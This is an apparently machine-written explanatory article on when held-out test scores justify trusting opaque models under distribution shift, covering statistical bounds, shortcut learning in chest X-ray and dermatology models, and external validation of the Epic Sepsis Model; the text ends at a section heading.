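# When Good Held-Out Performance Justifies Trusting an Opaque Model Under Distribution Shift

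## What does a held-out test measure, and when does it stop applying?

A held-out test is the standard way to measure how well a machine learning model performs. Developers fit the model to one set of examples, then count its errors on other examples from the same source that they did not use for fitting. The score matters most for an opaque model, one whose users cannot see why it produces an output, because they have little else to go on. The main reason the score may stop applying is distribution shift, a difference between the cases developers used to train and test the model and the cases it meets in use. For example, if a hospital in another city buys the model, or the original hospital replaces its scanners, staff must decide whether the original score still applies.

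The problem is well documented in medicine because a later diagnosis often shows whether the model was right. The same question arises for the large general-purpose AI systems that companies now release.

Held-out testing is older than these systems. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace its rise to DARPA, the US military's research agency. Early AI researchers had promised DARPA machine translation and object recognition within a few years but had not delivered. In the late 1980s the agency began to judge AI research by performance on shared, concrete problems, using data withheld from the model builders. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls splitting the data the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

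### Splitting the data

Developers usually split their data into three parts. They fit the model on the training set, use a tuning set (machine learning texts call it the validation set) to choose between versions of the model, and keep the test set for a final measurement. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, did this when they built models to predict which patients would die in hospital. They kept 20% of each year's records for testing, and used 56% of the total for training and 24% for tuning.

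The tuning set cannot also serve as the test set, because the version that scores best on it tends to have been lucky. Suppose twenty versions of a model all have a true error rate of 10%. On any particular tuning set, some will have an error rate of 9% and some 11%, and the developer will pick one with 9%. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) adds that calling a dataset a test set does not prevent this bias. If a developer dislikes a test result, tries another method and keeps whichever did better on the test set, that set has been used for selection and the better score is now biased too.

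The error from reusing a test set depends on how the developer chooses the models. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), if the developer fixes k models in advance and tests them all on n cases, the scores can differ from the models' true performance by an amount on the order of √(log k / n). If the developer uses earlier scores to design each new model, the bias can reach the order of √(k/n). For 100 models and 10,000 cases, these are roughly 2 and 10 percentage points. This worst case seems to be rare, and replication studies suggest that popular test sets have stayed useful through years of reuse.

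### How close the score comes to the truth

A held-out test measures R̂, the share of test cases that a model gets wrong. We use it to estimate R, the probability that the model will get a fresh case from the same source wrong, which we can't observe directly. R̂ is a fair estimate of R because test cases and fresh cases come from the same source, and swapping one for the other would not change the finished model. Each test case is then like a coin flip that lands on "error" with probability R, and R̂ is the share of n flips that land on "error".

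This reasoning has conditions, and Freiesleben and Zezulka list them. The test data must be independent of the model, the cases must be independent draws from a single distribution (the full pattern of how often each kind of case occurs), and there must be enough of them. How many is enough follows from an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963:

P(|R̂ − R| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

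Here ε is the size of the discrepancy. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40 / (2n)). With 10,000 independent test cases, ε is 0.0136, so with 95% confidence the true error is within about 1.4 percentage points of the measured error. With 1,000 cases the margin is 4.3 points, and with 100 it is 13.6 points. Halving the margin requires four times as many cases.

The formula does not depend on the model's number of parameters, its internal workings, or whether anyone understands it. A simple checklist and a neural network with a billion parameters get the same guarantee from the same 10,000 cases, which is a large part of why held-out testing appeals to people who must judge opaque models.

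Test cases may not be independent, even though the formula for the margin of error assumes they are. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a hip-fracture model tested on 5,970 X-rays from 2,256 patients. The model is likely to be right on both or wrong on both of two images from the same patient, so the effective number of cases is smaller than the number of images, and the true margin of error is wider than the formula gives.

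Hoeffding's inequality gives a much looser bound than necessary when failures are rare. Suppose a model fails with probability p and a tester sees no failures in n independent cases. The chance of this is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that gives at least a 5% chance of seeing no failures solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and for large n it is close to 3/n. This is called the rule of three. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, used the rule to calculate in advance that seeing no liver problems in 1,250 patients would put the true rate below 2.4 per 1,000, with 95% confidence. The one-sided Hoeffding bound for the same result is about 35 per 1,000.

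The rule also shows how much testing strong safety claims require. To bound a failure rate at one in a million, a tester needs about three million cases without a failure. Someone must also be able to recognise a failure in each case. For this reason, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who meet a report of zero events to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked.

### What the score counts

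A single error rate combines mistakes with very different consequences, so medical researchers use several measures. Most diagnostic models produce a risk score and flag a patient when the score exceeds a threshold set by the hospital. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it doesn't flag. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity.

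AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a decision threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen ill patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Clinical papers often call it the c-statistic.

AUC depends only on ranking, so it does not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among patients whom a well-calibrated model puts at 20% risk, about 20% turn out to have the condition. Halving every predicted risk would make a well-calibrated model underestimate risk but leave its AUC unchanged. Something similar happened to EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, in which its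 AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85. By the end of the period, the average predicted risk was 7.6%, but 2.8% of patients died.

Sample size also needs more care with these measures than with a plain error rate. Sensitivity is calculated only from patients who are ill. If 1% of the 10,000 people in a test are ill, the sensitivity estimate uses only 100 cases, and Hoeffding's margin for it is 13.6 points.

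The measure closest to a clinician's experience is positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, it depends directly on how common the condition is. Take a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity and give it 1,000 patients, first on a ward where 34% have the disease and then in a screening programme where 1% do:

| | 34% ill | 1% ill |
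|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 340 | 10 |
| Correct alarms | 306 | 9 |
| Healthy patients | 660 | 990 |
| False alarms | 66 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 82% | 8% |

The model classifies 90% of patients correctly in both places, yet in the screening programme eleven of every twelve alarms are false. This can happen without any flaw in the model. Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, that strong discrimination (the ability to tell ill patients from healthy ones, which AUC measures) can coexist with poor predictive value when a condition is rare.

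### Three ways for the cases to change

Moving from the ward to the screening programme is one kind of distribution shift. To define the standard kinds, write x for what the model receives, such as an X-ray or a set of blood results, and y for the truth it has to predict. Let P be the distribution of cases in training and testing, and Q the distribution in use. Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024), in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, distinguish three shifts:

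- **Covariate shift** is a change in the inputs: P(x) ≠ Q(x), while P(y|x) = Q(y|x). Example: a hospital's patients grow older, but a given set of results still carries the same risk.
- **Label shift**, or prevalence shift, is a change in how common each outcome is: P(y) ≠ Q(y), while P(x|y) = Q(x|y). Example: an epidemic makes a disease more common without altering its symptoms.
- **Concept shift** is a change in the relation between input and outcome: P(y|x) ≠ Q(y|x), in the simplest case with P(x) = Q(x). Example: after 2020, a patchy pattern on a chest X-ray that had meant bacterial pneumonia could mean COVID-19.

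Authors do not use these names consistently. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2020), for instance, uses "label shift" for a change in P(y|x), so checking the symbols is safer than relying on the name.

Each kind of shift affects a held-out score differently. Under pure label shift, ill and healthy patients each look as they did before, so sensitivity and specificity carry over but positive predictive value does not. The table above shows an example. Under covariate shift, the right answer for any given input is unchanged, but the model may receive more of the inputs on which it was always weak, which raises its average error. Concept shift is the worst of the three. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that no learning method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels, since such changes originate outside the data it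 learned from.

Real changes usually combine more than one kind of shift. In the hospital records that Fernández-Narro and colleagues studied, the largest break came when staff switched from an international system of about 13,000 diagnosis codes to its successor, which has about 68,000. Although the researchers had grouped both sets of codes into common chapters, they found shifts in the inputs and in the relation between inputs and deaths, along with a drop in model performance.

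A larger test set does not solve this. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap between the measured error and the true error under P. A million more cases from P would let us estimate that true error almost exactly, but the error under Q would be as uncertain as before. Estimating the error under Q requires either data from Q or an assumption about what P and Q have in common.

### Three claims that a good score might support

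A model can be opaque in two ways. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, defines a black box as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. Deep neural networks are usually too complicated for even the people who built them to understand. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, is opaque because its owner keeps the formula secret. The formula may not be especially sophisticated, since Rudin reports that three short rules based on age and past crimes predict about as well. Buyers of either kind of model have to rely on outcome-based validation, which means judging the system only by its outputs and their results.

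Medicine distinguishes two levels of validation, a term that here has nothing to do with the tuning set. Internal validation tests a model on new cases from the institutions that supplied its training data, usually with a held-out test. External validation tests it on cases from other institutions, though some authors also count later patients at the same institution. Abdelqader and colleagues write that internal validation "almost always overstates real-world performance", and the figures mostly support this. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 models for cardiovascular disease whose median AUC was 0.76 in the developers' data and 0.64 in outside data. About a third of that fall came from the outside patients being more alike, which makes them harder to rank. Van Calster and colleagues consider even a good external result "only a snapshot" of one place at one time.

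Suppose a model for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays does very well on held-out images. Its developer might draw any of three conclusions from this result.

The most modest claim is that the model is accurate on further patients from the same hospitals in the same period. A held-out test supports this claim directly, with a margin of error that can be calculated, provided that the cases were independent and nobody used them to choose the model.

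A stronger claim is that the model will be accurate at a hospital that contributed no data. The held-out score is some evidence for this, but only when combined with a belief about how that hospital differs from the one that supplied the data. External validation replaces part of that belief with measurement.

The developer might also conclude that the model works for the intended reason, by responding to signs of disease in the lungs rather than to something else in the image that happens to accompany disease at these hospitals. Some real models have relied on such accompanying features. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe this kind of inference as a measurement plus a set of assumptions, and they borrow the term "construct validity" from psychology for the study of those assumptions. An IQ test poses a similar problem, because the examiner observes a score on a set of puzzles and needs a theory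 to infer intelligence from it.

Accuracy on the held-out images cannot settle this last claim. A model that relies on the lungs and one that relies on an accompanying mark will have identical scores if they give the same answer on every test image, however large the test set is. Their answers differ only on images where the disease appears without the mark or the mark without the disease, and a test set from the same hospitals may contain very few of those.

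## How can a model score well by using the wrong features?

Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the right answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which a small neural network learned to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to random guessing when the shapes were moved, because it had learned to go by position. Going by shape or counting white pixels would also have fitted the training pictures, since the moons were smaller as well as differently shaped. All three rules would do well on a held-out test with the same layout, so a good score could not show which one the network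 had learned.

### Pneumonia and the hospital of origin

Hospital data contain shortcuts too. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the 42,396 images from Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% of the 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of the 3,807 from a network in Indiana. The rates differ partly because most Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff take to inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The Indiana patients were all outpatients.

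The researchers trained a standard neural network on NIH and Mount Sinai images together, holding out 20% of each hospital's patients for testing. Its AUC was 0.931 on the held-out images and 0.815 on images from Indiana, which had contributed no training data.

The internal score is odd even without the Indiana result, because the same model scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai test images alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones alone. A model that scores higher on two hospitals' images combined than on either hospital's alone must be getting part of its score from differences between the hospitals.

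To see how much there is to gain, imagine a rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. The study's counts show how well it would do:

| | Mount Sinai | NIH | Share from Mount Sinai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 14,515 | 1,353 | 91.5% |
| No pneumonia | 27,881 | 110,767 | 20.1% |

AUC counts a tie between a positive and a negative image as half a correct ranking. The rule ranks a pair correctly if the positive image is from Mount Sinai and the negative one is from NIH, which has probability 0.915 × 0.799 = 0.731. The two images tie if they come from the same hospital, which has probability 0.252. The AUC is therefore 0.731 + 0.252/2 = 0.857. Zech and colleagues ran this rule on the test images and got 0.861. Their networks trained on a single hospital scored 0.750 (NIH) and 0.802 (Mount Sinai) on held-out images from the same hospital.

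A network can use this rule only if it can recognise the hospital from the image. A separate network trained to do this identified the correct hospital for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right. Covering the token would have done little to hide the hospital. When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

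This shows that the information was available, but not that the pneumonia model used it. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues built five artificial datasets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. In every dataset, 5% of all patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied. In the table, the third column applies the formula above to each split, and the last two columns give the AUC of the network trained on that dataset.

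| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Sorting by hospital alone | Network, held-out images | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital did not help predict the disease, the network did about equally well on held-out images and in Indiana. As the hospital became more predictive, the held-out score rose but the Indiana score did not. The datasets had the same hospitals, size and overall prevalence, so the link between hospital and disease is the natural explanation. The effect also appeared whichever hospital had more pneumonia, so the explanation can't simply be that pneumonia is easier to see on Mount Sinai's images.

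The study's other results are weaker. Zech and colleagues made five comparisons between internal and external scores using the original data, and only three showed a significant drop. The network trained only on NIH data scored 0.025 lower in Indiana than at its own hospital, and the one trained only on Mount Sinai data scored 0.046 lower. Both differences could be due to chance. But Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the study could have missed a real drop. The 95% interval for the NIH network's score there ran from 0.644 to 0.807.

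The other two significant drops came from testing the NIH network at Mount Sinai and the Mount Sinai network at NIH. Labelling may partly explain these drops, because the software that labelled Mount Sinai's reports counted a case as positive even when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. In Indiana, the pooled network had the highest AUC, at 0.815 against 0.725 and 0.756 for the other two. Pooling made the held-out score a poor predictor of performance in Indiana, but there is no sign that it made the network worse for patients there.

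A model trained and used at a single hospital can still have this problem. Another of the researchers' networks correctly identified whether each of 6,254 test images came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had an inverted colour scheme. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

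### Drains, ink and scanners

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model trained on the NIH images. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the cases it missed had no drain, then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as having a drain or not.

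The model's overall AUC for detecting pneumothorax was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for cases with a chest drain and 0.77 for cases without. Of the pneumothoraces in the test set, 80% had a drain, so the overall score mostly measured how well the model found patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. The model was weakest on untreated pneumothoraces, which can be fatal.

External validation might not reveal that a model relies on chest drains. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, separates correlations that exist in the world from those that come from how the data was collected. The link between Mount Sinai and pneumonia came from combining particular datasets, so it didn't help in Indiana. But chest drains accompany pneumothorax wherever doctors use them to treat it. A model that relies on drains could therefore score well at many hospitals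 and still be of little use in an emergency department, where patients arrive without them.

Developers often look for weak spots by breaking results down by recorded attributes such as age and sex. This would have missed the drains, because the dataset did not record them. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) makes the same criticism of audits that rely on clinical records, which do not capture differences in the image signal. The problem is still open, but *Beyond Metadata* (2026) proposes a way to find such subgroups when the records are incomplete.

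In skin cancer diagnosis, researchers could test a suspected shortcut by adding it themselves. Clinicians sometimes mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before surgery. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) reports a test of a neural network already sold in Europe as a medical device. The researchers photographed 130 moles, 23 of them melanomas, with and without ink. Without ink, the network's specificity was 84.1%, or 17 false alarms among the 107 benign moles. With ink, specificity fell to 45.8%, or 58 false alarms. When the researchers cropped the images to remove the ink, it rose to 97.2%, or three false alarms.

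The marked and unmarked images showed the same moles, so the ink must have caused the extra false alarms. The study's explanation, that ink was more common on melanomas in the training images, is plausible but untested. AUC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922 because every mole in the marked set had ink and the network could still rank them against each other. A clinic using a fixed threshold would have noticed the problem much sooner than someone looking only at AUC.

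Hip fractures provide the most extreme result. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, built the hip-fracture model mentioned earlier. It had an AUC of 0.78. The researchers then asked how much of this came from the fracture itself. They paired each X-ray showing a fracture with one that did not, choosing the second at random or from a patient who was similar in various ways:

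- With random pairing, the AUC was 0.77.
- With pairs matched on age and sex, it was 0.76.
- With pairs also matched on body mass index, pain and recent falls, it was 0.67.
- With pairs also matched on hospital variables such as the scanner and the priority of the order, it was 0.52, about the same as guessing.

The hospital variables predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89 without any image. The X-rays also predicted the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00.

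This model was unusually likely to rely on the scanner. The researchers condensed each image into the ten numbers that captured the most variation between images, and the scanner's model was the best predictor of eight of them. They also had only 572 training images with fractures. When they repeated the matching on a hip-fracture model from Adelaide, its AUC stayed at 0.99. That model had about twice as many training images, and it located the hip joint before examining it at much higher resolution. The researchers had fewer variables to match on in Adelaide, so the test was less demanding, but the result still suggests that a model can learn to detect the fracture itself. However, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that the Adelaide model's sensitivity was 98.1% overall but 90.0% for subtle fractures.

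### Why training favours shortcuts

The simplest reason is that shortcuts often carry real information. Suppose a faint shadow is five times as common on X-rays with pneumonia as on X-rays without it. An image with this shadow has a 72% chance of being positive at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of images show pneumonia, but only about a 6% chance at NIH. A network that ignored the hospital would have to treat these two images alike and would make more errors on the pooled data, so training favors a network that takes the hospital into account.

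More data from the same sources would not change this. Geirhos and colleagues point out that even very large datasets usually contain many shortcuts. Training of this kind uses whatever features separate the classes in the data, whether or not a person would consider them part of the definition. The network's design can make a difference, however. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which responds to local patterns wherever they appear in an image, could not have used the position shortcut with the stars and moons.

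A model's use of shortcuts is harder to explain when the right feature is sufficient on its own. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, study this with linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add the results and choose a class by the sign of the total. For example, a classifier could tell cows from camels in every training photograph by the animal's shape alone. But if most of the cows are on grass and most of the camels are on sand, two mechanisms lead it to use the background as well.

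Nagarajan and colleagues call the first mechanism geometric skew. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error. When a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, gradient descent tends in the long run towards the smallest weights that put every example at least a set margin on the correct side. They found that fitting more images requires larger weights, and they suspect this is because larger samples contain more unusual examples. A classifier that uses only shape needs shape weights large enough to fit every photograph. If it also gives some weight to the background, it can use that to classify most of the cows on grass and camels on sand, and the shape weights need only be large enough for the few exceptions. The weights are then smaller overall than if the classifier used shape alone.

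Let r be the size of the shape weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all the photographs. If the background feature is +1 or −1 and the required margin is 1, the weight w on the background satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

When exceptions are very rare, r is small. With r = 0.01, w is at least 0.8. Moving a cow from grass to sand then lowers its score by 2w, which is at least 1.6, so a cow that just met the margin of 1 is misclassified. When the background is unrelated to the animal, r is close to 1 and w has to be close to 0.

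The other mechanism, statistical skew, comes from how gradient descent proceeds, and it occurs even when the smallest weights that fit the data would ignore the background. At the start, every photograph has equal influence. If the background agrees with the animal in a share p of the photographs, the first step moves the background weight by an amount proportional to p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. For p = 0.9 this is 0.8, compared with 1 for a shape feature of the same scale. Later steps could undo this, but they get smaller as the errors shrink. The background's influence relative to shape falls only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so halving it requires roughly squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million.

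To check this in neural networks, the researchers started with a set of images in which an added feature agreed with the label half the time. They then copied the images in which it agreed until these outnumbered the others ten to one. The copies added no information and did not change the geometry, but networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the added feature.

The proofs cover only linear classifiers on deliberately easy tasks, and the experiments used small images with artificial shortcuts. For medical images, the simpler explanation may often be enough, since signs of disease are rarely clear in every case. But according to the theory, making the right feature perfectly informative would not completely solve the problem.

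### Why another hospital's data can make matters worse

One natural response is to train on data from more hospitals. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *When More is Less*, using four public collections of chest X-rays and nine labels, such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart. For each label and each pair of hospitals, they trained one model on data from the first hospital and another on data from both, then tested each model on patients from both hospitals. They divided the test patients into four groups (with and without the condition, at each hospital) and recorded each model's accuracy on the group where it did worst.

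Adding the second hospital lowered this worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons, or 43%. This is surprising because the extra data came from a hospital that was part of the test. When the researchers kept the total amount of training data fixed, the share rose to 51%.

The explanation is the same as in Zech and colleagues' study. Within a single hospital's data, knowing the hospital can't help predict the disease. Combining data from two hospitals with different disease rates creates a correlation between hospital and disease that was not in either dataset. Suppose that hospital A has more pneumonia than hospital B. The rule "ill if from A, healthy if from B" is right about ill patients at A and healthy patients at B, and wrong about everyone else. In 37 of the 47 cases where worst-group accuracy fell, accuracy rose for the patients this rule gets right and fell for those it gets wrong.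 Using real signs of disease should not have lowered accuracy for either set of patients.

These results don't contradict the pooled network's good score in Indiana, because an average can improve while one group does worse. The practical harm is harder to judge. The median worst-group accuracy for pneumonia was 16%, which suggests the models were missing most of the ill patients at one hospital. But some of the harm may come from using one decision threshold for hospitals with very different disease rates, which a hospital could correct by setting its own threshold.

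Compton and colleagues also tried removing the correlation between hospital and disease by discarding healthy patients' X-rays from the hospital with less disease until both hospitals had the same prevalence. This balancing improved on ordinary pooling in 45 of the 47 cases where pooling had done harm, but only 33 of those balanced models beat a model trained on one hospital. Balancing reduced performance in 26 of the 61 cases where pooling had helped, probably because it discarded data.

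Another option is to collect images of ill and healthy patients from the same places from the start. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) compared two models for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays. One was trained on COVIDx, a public dataset, and had an AUC of 1.00 on its own test images but between 0.57 and 0.61 on three outside datasets. The other was trained on images from Henry Ford Health in Michigan, which had collected positive and negative cases at the same hospitals over the same months. Its AUC was 0.78 on its own test images and between 0.75 and 0.79 on the same outside datasets.

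To find out what was wrong with COVIDx, the researchers trained networks to recognise differences in image sharpness or contrast, using only normal X-rays so that the networks could learn nothing about disease. The sharpness network separated COVIDx's positive and negative images with an AUC of 0.84, and the contrast network with 0.81. On the three outside datasets, both performed close to chance. The two COVID-19 models had training sets of similar size, but the datasets may have differed in other ways, so sharpness and contrast may not explain the whole gap.

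## Why did a widely used sepsis alarm do worse than its developer reported?

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail, and about one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague. Many hospitals therefore use software that monitors patients' electronic records and alerts staff when the risk looks high. One of the most common programs is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, whose record software runs in more than half of American hospitals.

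Epic built the first version from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. It is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted items from the patient's record and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. This kind of formula is simple enough to understand, so critics objected to it being proprietary. Epic replied that its customers could see the full formula and inputs. But the documents describing the model's performance were confidential, and no outside researchers had reviewed them.

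### The Michigan test

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at the University of Michigan's health system, which had supplied none of Epic's development data. The AUC there was 0.63 over 38,455 hospitalisations, 2,552 of them with sepsis.

Michigan's threshold for an alert was a score of 6, within the range that Epic recommended. The study's totals give these counts:

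| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases while raising an alert for 18% of all hospitalisations. Only 12% of those alerts were correct, so staff would have to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis if they responded just to each patient's first alert. If they reassessed patients every time the score passed the threshold, to find those who would develop sepsis within four hours, they would need 109 assessments per case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

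An alarm is most useful for patients whom doctors would otherwise treat too late. Of the 843 sepsis patients the model flagged, 183 had not received antibiotics within three hours of onset. Of the 1,709 it missed, 60% received antibiotics in time and about 680 did not. The model therefore flagged roughly 21% of the patients treated late and 39% of those treated on time. Obvious cases may simply be easier for both doctors and the model to recognize, but we would also expect this difference if the model's predictions depended partly on what doctors were already doing.

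Epic disputed the study in a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It said the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and had picked a low threshold suited to a rapid response team that wants to flag more possible cases. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

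The choice of threshold doesn't explain the low AUC, because AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but not missed cases. The 183 patients are a better argument for the model, although clinicians would have had to respond to about 38 alerts to find each one.

### Which patients count as having sepsis

Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from how each side defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained the difference in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified cases from billing codes and set the onset of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan team counted patients who met public health surveillance criteria or who had diagnosis codes plus signs of inflammation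 and organ failure within six hours of one another.

Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. Both sets of figures can be correct, because Epic measured how well the model predicts that doctors will recognise sepsis and bill for it, while the Michigan team measured how well it predicts something closer to the illness itself. In the earlier notation, a new definition changes y, so P(y|x) can change even if the patients stay the same.

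Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, measured how much the definition matters. They ran the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 hospital encounters in Massachusetts and scored the same predictions against three standard definitions:

| Definition | Main use | Sepsis cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
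| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

Changing only the definition of sepsis shifted the AUC by 0.09. Dutta and colleagues also cite a test of the first version that used diagnosis codes to identify sepsis and found an AUC of 0.83, the top of Epic's reported range.

### How the model could repeat what doctors already suspected

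Epic's way of dating sepsis also causes label leakage, in which information about the answer gets into the model's inputs. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2:00 and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The first version of the model used antibiotics as an input, so the order raises the patient's score at 2:15. At 2:55 the patient formally meets the criteria for sepsis. A researcher who looks at scores from before 2:55 will count this as a successful early prediction, although the doctor already suspected sepsis and would have learned nothing from the alert.

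*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) covers 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used when doctors suspect sepsis) before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When doctors ordered antibiotics, the median order came 55 minutes before the patient met the criteria.

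The researchers took each patient's highest score up to a cutoff, then moved the cutoff earlier:

| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row includes scores from after the patient already had sepsis, so it doesn't show how well the model warns of sepsis early. The second row uses the usual test for such a model, and its result agrees with the earlier Michigan result. In the third row, 5% of alerts were correct, which is about what staff would have achieved by choosing patients at random, since 4.9% of all the hospitalisations involved sepsis.

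Kamran and colleagues also applied the cutoff for each kind of order separately. Using only scores from before the first blood culture order reduced the AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, the largest drop for any single order, while the cutoff for fluids reduced it to 0.61. Doctors tend to order blood cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis, so the time of that order is a good marker of when their suspicion entered the record. Like the chest drains on the X-rays, these orders identify patients whom doctors have already noticed.

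Leakage probably doesn't account for the whole fall to 0.47. An earlier cutoff also gives the model less data. The median sepsis patient had 79 laboratory and medication orders on record when they met the criteria, but only 22 at the first sign of treatment. To separate the two effects, the researchers built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell by 0.15, so the difficulty of predicting earlier could explain more than half of Epic's drop. Still, the simple model did almost as well as Epic's by the usual test, and slightly better before treatment began.

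### Variation between hospitals

Michigan might have been an unusually hard place for the model. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Lyons, Hofford and colleagues, 2023) compared nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from 2020 to 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several health conditions and more cancer patients (University of Michigan, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. These characteristics probably occur together, so it is hard to tell from only nine hospitals which mattered most.

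*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined the nine hospitals' results with those of two other studies and found an average AUC of 0.65. It attributed 99.7% of the variation between results to real differences rather than chance. With samples this large, even modest differences would produce a figure close to 100%, so the figure doesn't show how much the hospitals differed. The average suggests that Michigan's 0.63 was fairly typical.

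### The second version

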